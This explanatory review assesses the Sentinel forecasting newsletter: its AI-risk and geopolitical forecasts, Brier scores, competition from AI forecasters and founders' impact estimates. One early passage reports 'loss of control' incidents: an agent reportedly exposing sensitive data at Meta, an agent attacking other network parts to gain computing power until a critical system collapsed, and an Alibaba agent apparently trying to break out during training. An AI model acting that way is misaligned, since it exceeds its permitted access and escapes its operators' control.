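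If five or fewer people answered, and the lowest, middle and highest answers were $10 billion, $100 billion and $300 billion, the ordinary average would be at least $104 billion, so only a geometric mean could be as low as $78 billion. Both figures are for a very bad year, and the team didn't publish the damage it thought most likely.

AI-assisted attacks have become more common since then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre also said that the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. This suggests many more small losses, which would count towards the $15 billion only if they were part of one campaign.

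On 23 March the forecasters had given a 5% chance (3% to 7%) that a "loss of control" incident, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, would cause more than $100 million in damage in 2026. An AI agent at Meta had reportedly shown sensitive data to people who weren't allowed to see it. Dan Lahav, an AI security researcher, also described an agent at an unnamed Californian company that attacked other parts of the network to get more computing power, until a critical system collapsed. The Meta case could equally be an ordinary software fault, and the forecasters didn't explain in the newsletter how they would tell the two apart.

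The forecasters were wary of the more dramatic stories. When researchers at Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME had apparently tried to break out during training, one forecaster thought it possible but wondered why companies with more powerful agents hadn't reported the same thing. They also discussed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew a lot of attention in early 2026. One thought the agents were too weak to do harm. Another pointed out that the agents ran on many people's accounts, so a danger arising among them could be harder to spot in advance than a group trying to make a biological weapon.

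### Whether the AI companies will survive

On 2 February the forecasters gave a 12% chance (8% to 20%) that OpenAI, Anthropic or both would collapse by the end of 2027. A $100 billion deal between OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had stalled, and some forecasters thought OpenAI would find it harder to raise money. Within weeks Anthropic seemed to be in more danger than OpenAI. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk.

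In the worst case the forecasters discussed, the government, its contractors and the contractors' suppliers would have to stop using Anthropic's models, and the courts might act too late to save the company. Some thought Anthropic could survive even that, and others doubted that the Pentagon would go so far. Their 90% range for Anthropic's value at the end of 2026 ran from about zero to $1.8 trillion, which is too wide to be of much use.

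On 2 March they gave these estimates:

| Question | Combined estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Will the designation be reversed by the end of 2027? | 72% | 65% to 80% |
| If not, will Anthropic raise money at a higher valuation by the end of 2026? | 34% | 19% to 60% |
| If not, will Anthropic collapse by the end of 2027? | 24% | 5% to 50% |

The first and third rows together imply about a 7% chance that the designation stays and Anthropic collapses. The second row's timing is flawed because no one will know whether its condition holds until the end of 2027, a year after the fundraising deadline.

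Anthropic has done better than these figures suggest, even though the designation still stood in mid-November. A federal appeals court had upheld it two to one in September, after a court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic filed to go public in October. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company also had an operating loss and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, so a collapse by the end of 2027 is possible, but 24% now looks too high.

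### Laws, treaties and jobs

Sentinel's forecasters expect American politicians to talk about AI dangers more than they legislate on them:

| Date (2026) | Question | Combined estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Will a federal moratorium on building data centres become law before 2029? | 4% | 2% to 7% |
| 23 February | Will an international AI body that includes the US and China exist, or a treaty provide for one, before 2029? | 6.6% | 4% to 10% |
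| 6 April | Will at least two senators from each party cosponsor an AI bill that mentions existential or extinction risk before 20 January 2029? | 39% | 15% to 60% |
| 6 April | Will they cosponsor one that mentions widespread job loss from AI by then? | 61% | 35% to 80% |

The forecasters noted that the moratorium would need Republican votes and might face a veto, and that most Democrats in Congress, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, had declined to endorse it fully. Within six weeks, Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. One forecaster still gave it "less than a zero percent chance" of passing, though the team thought a version could pass after a large disaster involving AI.

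The international body would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and would set at least some safety rules. The Trump administration had just said it "totally" rejected global governance of AI, so the forecasters argued mainly about China. One thought China was not far behind, didn't trust the United States to keep an agreement, and wanted powerful AI for its armed forces if everyone else was going to have it. Another thought China was clearly losing the race and so had less to give up. That forecaster added that Xi Jinping had publicly called for international rules, and that China might want a deal if it believed American executives who spoke of using superintelligence to dominate the world.

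The team was less sceptical about action by the American government alone. Before a planned summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing, the forecasters gave a 32% chance that the federal government would regulate the release of all new models from the leading laboratories by 3 November 2026, whether by law or executive order, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily. The digest also cited legal experts who doubted that the president could require vetting of new models without Congress. The rules that took shape in 2026 came mainly from the states. California's law took effect in January, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

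The job-loss bill seems more likely than the extinction bill because voters can see layoffs, but AI's effect on American employment has been small so far. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Unemployment was 4.0% in November.

Tolga Bilge has a professional interest in these questions through ControlAI, which campaigns for governments to restrict the most powerful AI. In April the newsletter linked to a ControlAI post as its source for Trump's remark that there should be government safeguards and a kill switch for some AI agents. Sentinel doesn't name the forecaster behind each estimate, so readers can't tell whether Bilge's are unusually high. There is no sign in the estimates of 4% and 6.6% that the team as a whole is letting its hopes influence its forecasts.

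### Taiwan and trade

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a Chinese attack would be a disaster for the AI industry as well as the island. In early March 2026, Chinese military flights near Taiwan almost stopped. Observers had counted two aircraft, compared with 86 in the same period a year earlier. Some people online took this as a sign that China was about to invade, partly because April weather suits a landing.

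The forecasters disagreed. They thought China might be saving fuel while the war in Iran disrupted oil supplies, or making a friendly gesture before Xi met Trump. On 9 March they gave a 0.8% chance (0.6% to about 1%) that China would invade any territory held by Taiwan before July, and a 0.5% chance (0.2% to about 1%) of a full-scale invasion. The first figure includes the second, so they thought an invasion would more likely than not target the main island rather than only a small island near China's coast. The large-scale flights had resumed by the next issue, and China did not invade before July. The forecasters had also given a 33% chance (15% to 55%) of a major Chinese exercise around Taiwan in April. The newsletter had reported none by 20 April.

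In November 2025, Sentinel's team gave a 71% chance (55% to 90%) that the Supreme Court would rule against the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The court did so in February 2026, but Trump limited the ruling's effect by immediately announcing a 15% global tariff under a different law. Sempere cited an estimate that the new tariff could replace about 73% of the lost revenue.

### Sur's own views

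Sur does not appear to have published a personal probability of an AI catastrophe. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) included "superintelligence soon and quite dangerous" among its estimates of possible precursors of existential risk, but those are the group's judgments.

Sur has stated his views on AI mostly in writing with Sempere. The two have argued that dangers from AI will require people to notice and respond faster. On Sentinel's podcast, Sur has discussed military command with Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons. He has also interviewed Ivan Vendrov about recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online. His choice of guests suggests he is interested in how AI changes institutions and public debate, but he may not share their views.

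In 2025 they suggested that drones might matter sooner than language models. In April 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that robots had captured a Russian position without soldiers, which Sentinel's team believed was the first such case in any war. But during the war in Iran, the Pentagon also used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, within a targeting system made by Palantir to select and rank hundreds of targets. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Sempere quoted, 20 people did work that had taken more than 2,000 in Iraq.

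## How accurate and how useful the forecasts have been

In the week before Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, a 56% chance of losing. He lost, and the opposition took two-thirds of the seats, as Sempere wrote the next day. The forecasters had considered the correct outcome only slightly more likely than not, so someone who had said 90% would deserve more credit.

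The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The forecast that gave Orbán a 56% chance of losing scores (1 − 0.56)² = 0.19, and a forecast of 90% would have scored 0.01. If Orbán had won, the two would have scored 0.31 and 0.81, so the more confident forecast also risked a larger penalty. A team's Brier score is the average over all its forecasts.

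Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts. If a team is well calibrated, about 20% of the events it gives a 20% chance will happen. A calibration chart plots the stated probabilities against how often the events happened. A team can be well calibrated without knowing much. For example, someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score rewards calibration too, but it also rewards forecasters for giving rain a higher probability on days when it rains than on days when it doesn't.

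### The published score

In November 2025, Sur and Sempere published a calibration chart and a Brier score of 0.1777. A well-calibrated forecaster who was 77% sure of every answer would expect about the same score. The founders added that it was unclear what to compare the score with, because they don't choose questions by difficulty.

The difficulty of the questions can greatly change a team's average Brier score. Seven of the team's forecasts about Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, made between March 2025 and March 2026, have clear outcomes, and their average score is 0.34, which is worse than always saying 50%. But the questions were hard, the sample is tiny, and several of the answers depended on what Donald Trump decided to do. If the forecasters had also answered seven questions as easy as whether China would invade Taiwan by July 2026, to which they gave 0.8%, their average would have fallen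 to 0.17. That is slightly better than the published score, but they would have shown hardly any more skill.

Sentinel asks about many alarming events that usually don't happen, which can make a score look better than the forecaster's skill warrants. If 23% of the events had happened, a person who answered "23%" every time would also have scored about 0.177. The founders did not say in the text of their post how often the events happened or how many forecasts the score covered.

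They suggested two possible comparisons, the scores of individual Samotsvety forecasters and the score on AI questions at Metaculus, a site where thousands of people make forecasts. In March 2023 Metaculus users' combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI and 0.126 across all subjects. The site's own weighted combination of their forecasts scored 0.168 on AI. Sentinel's 0.1777 is better than the 0.237 and worse than the other two, but none is a close match because Sentinel's questions cover war, disease and politics as well as AI. The scores also depend on which forecasts are counted. The 0.126 averages over the whole period that each question was open. Scoring only the final forecasts, when the answer was often nearly obvious, would have given 0.092.

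A Brier score also can't be used for forecasts of dates and quantities, including one of the team's better recent ones. In April 2026 the forecasters were asked when a freely downloadable model would be as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and their average date was 15 December. Sentinel announced in a headline on 5 October that an open model had reached Mythos's level at hacking, the skill that had caused the alarm. For that skill, the date was ten weeks earlier than the average forecast but well inside the forecasters' 90% range.

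Forecasts of rare catastrophes are the hardest to score. After a year with no nuclear launch by India or Pakistan, Sempere's forecast of 0.2% gets a Brier score of 0.000004 and Kapur's forecast of 0.5% gets 0.000025, where lower is better. If there had been a launch, they would have scored 0.996 and 0.990. Kapur's probability was two and a half times Sempere's, but their scores barely differ in either case. Someone who always forecasts 0% will score better than both in every year without a launch. Other scoring rules give an unlimited penalty for a wrong forecast of 0%, but only after the catastrophe has happened. Sentinel's score therefore almost entirely reflects its forecasts of lesser events. Skill at those is some reason to trust the team's forecasts of rare catastrophes, though nobody can check how far it carries over.

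In March 2026 a reader asked for calibration figures in the newsletter regularly, or at least occasionally, and another seconded the request. Sentinel pointed them to a note that Sempere had posted on Substack and offered to mention it in the next issue. No outsider appears to have audited the forecasts. Betting on them would be one outside test. In 2025 a reader suggested that the team could earn money on prediction markets, and Sempere answered that doing this successfully would take too much of his time, but that he was considering it in case Sentinel failed.

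### Samotsvety's reputation

Much of the confidence in Sentinel comes from Samotsvety's earlier win in CSET-Foretell, a forecasting competition run by a research centre at Georgetown University. Sentinel did not yet exist. Scott Alexander called the winning margin "absolutely obscene" and cited a description of the group as about twice as good as the next-best team on the relative Brier score. A relative score compares people who answered the same questions, so hard questions count against everyone equally. Sentinel's own figure does not make this comparison.

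The win is good evidence about the people who took part, but weaker evidence about Sentinel. Sentinel shares several forecasters with Samotsvety, but it writes its own questions, works to a weekly deadline and includes an anonymous geopolitics specialist whose record outsiders can't look up. Saul Munn, a supporter of Sentinel, wrote on Manifund that Samotsvety was "far and away, the best forecasting team in the world". Sempere, replying to the same remark elsewhere, said it seemed overstated. He described the Swift Centre, Good Judgment Inc and Metaculus's professionals as "pretty good as well", and thought his own team's advantage over them was focus.

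Sur isn't one of the forecasters, so his reputation doesn't depend on a forecasting record. His one small success is a personal bet he won against Petar Buyukliev about the 2024 American elections, which Buyukliev paid by donating to Sentinel.

### Competition from AI forecasters

In 2026 human forecasters lost most of their lead over machines. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) described the new systems as ordinary leading models inside a program that takes them through a long research process. One founder told Alexander that such a system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed this and similar stories, though they came from people with companies to promote. The same month, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a more measured conclusion from its own test of people and machines in *AI models have likely reached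 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), while he was working with an AI forecasting company. In late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. On 20 August, with the contest still under way, a bot called laertes was in first place, about 40 points ahead of the best human.

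The most careful comparison is a series in which Metaculus sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
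| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much by chance about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places on the combined leaderboard, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so a buyer who picked a bot at random would probably do much worse than one who hired a professional.

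These results are awkward for Sentinel, which sells human judgment, because its forecasters may now have a very small edge over AI models on well-defined questions, or none. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced something close to an automated rival, a public dashboard called AIRO on which four leading models estimate the chance of disasters. In September the models' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. A panel of experts had given 2% by 2050. The institute argues that models can answer far more questions than people can, don't tire, and can revise their answers as the news changes.

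Rare events are a problem for machine forecasts too. The four models' estimates for 2050 ran from 1.5% to 7.5%, and good results on ordinary questions don't show which of them is closest. The models also answer questions the institute has written in advance, so a danger nobody had imagined would not appear on the dashboard as a separate item.

Sentinel's best answer is probably that it chooses what to ask. The contests measure only skill at estimating probabilities, not skill at noticing that an event, such as six bombers heading to an island base, deserves a question. Language models already do much of the first sorting at Sentinel, though, and will presumably get better at it. The founders seem to expect this. In November 2025 they wrote that the forecasters were willing to help build software that captured their skills, and to spend less time reading X and more time deciding what the software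 should watch.

A good bot could also help with the scoring problem. If it answered each week's questions before seeing the team's estimates, Sentinel could compare the team's score with the bot's and show readers whether the forecasters were improving on it.

### Who reads the newsletter, and what for

The newsletter had 552 subscribers in November 2024 and 3,936 a year later. The founders also reported 21,900 followers on Twitter, where the posts drew between 1,000 and 30,000 views a week, with more views when the news was worse. Sentinel does not seem to have published a newer subscriber count, but it still publishes the newsletter about once a week. It sent issue #44 of the year on 2 November 2026, four days after a special report on rising government bond rates.

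Thirty-nine subscribers were paying an average of about $670 a year, or $26,100 in total, for a newsletter anyone can read for free. Sur and Sempere take this as proof that readers find it valuable. The payments do show that a few people value it a lot, though some may be giving to a cause they like. They covered about 9% of Sentinel's spending, so Sentinel still depended on donors.

The founders said they had readers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and in the American government, and listed people who had "endorsed or amplified" Sentinel on Twitter. The list included Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at DeepMind, the podcaster Rob Wiblin, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, the intelligence commentator Malcolm Nance and the campaign group PauseAI. Amplifying can mean only sharing a post, and many of those listed work on AI safety or forecasting, so they were likely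 to be interested already. Sentinel seems to have received little attention from the general press and no detailed critique from anyone unconnected with it.

Several of Sentinel's donors used its newsletter as their main source of news, and one, Pablo Villalobos, recommended it to people who would pay for *The Economist*. JS Denain, a donor who read it weekly, wrote on Manifund in late 2024 that he thought all its value for him so far had come "from learning interesting things rather than from me making different decisions". He expected that to change if bird flu became bad enough to require action, because he would probably hear of it sooner through Sentinel.

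Denain's remark matters because Sentinel's founders want readers to act in time, not just to be informed. In a quiet year, outsiders can hardly tell a good warning service from a useless one, and a reader who changed nothing during 2024 may have been right not to. The evidence lacks a case in which someone moved money, changed a policy or left a city because of a Sentinel forecast and turned out to be right. Sentinel (2025) asked subscribers in a survey, "What have you used Sentinel for?" The answers would be the best evidence on this point, but they don't appear to be public.

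### The founders' estimate of their impact

In November 2025, Sur and Sempere estimated that with full funding Sentinel would avert 3.5 basis points of existential risk, with a range of 0.4 to 11. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so averting 3.5 of them would lower a 10% risk to 9.965%.

They compared this with a threshold of $20 million per basis point, which assumes the world has $20 billion to spend on preventing a 10% chance (1,000 basis points) of existential catastrophe. The founders had explained a year earlier that if every project beat such a benchmark, and donors spent all the money, the risk would fall to zero. Sentinel's full budget was about $1.6 million, or roughly $460,000 per basis point, which is 44 times better than the threshold. The bottom of their range gives $4 million per basis point, still five times better.

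The assumed total risk of 10% has little effect on the result. If the total risk were 1%, each basis point would be worth ten times as much money, but Sentinel would presumably avert a tenth as many, so the ratio would stay at 44. The ratio compares the share of the world's money for this purpose that Sentinel would spend, one part in 12,500, with the share of the risk it would remove, about one part in 286.

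The second share is harder to believe, and estimating it means multiplying several guesses. Munn's doubts about Sentinel are a good guide to them. He wondered how likely it was that the catastrophes would be of a kind Sentinel could help with, whether the team would forecast one, and whether it could then prevent or lessen it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all existential risk is of the right kind, that Sentinel has a 10% chance of giving a useful warning that nobody else would have given, and that such a warning has a 7% chance of averting the disaster. Multiplying the three gives 0.35%, the share the founders' estimate implies. If each guess were three and a half times too high, Sentinel would only just meet the threshold.

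An error of that size is easy to make, because nobody has data on the second and third guesses. The Brier score is weak evidence for the second, since forecasters can be accurate without being first. The third depends on someone acting on the warning. The estimate also assumes full funding, including for the emergency response programme, which had received no money. The founders' range leaves little room for the possibility that Sentinel makes no difference, although they had called the response team unproven.

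The estimate looks even bolder when expressed in lives. If an existential catastrophe means the death of all eight billion people, 3.5 basis points is worth 2.8 million lives on average, at less than a dollar each. Estimates about existential risk often look like this because the stakes are so large. That doesn't make them wrong, but a small mistake in a probability nobody can test changes the answer by millions of lives. Beating the threshold is also a fairly low bar for a donor with other options, since the best projects ought to do much better than the average.

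Sur and Sempere thought the figure was in one sense too low because it left out the value of what people would learn from the experiment and of helping readers understand events that don't threaten anyone's survival. But they warned that it "might also be too optimistic" because it was their own estimate. They published the model behind it and encouraged readers to enter their own numbers.
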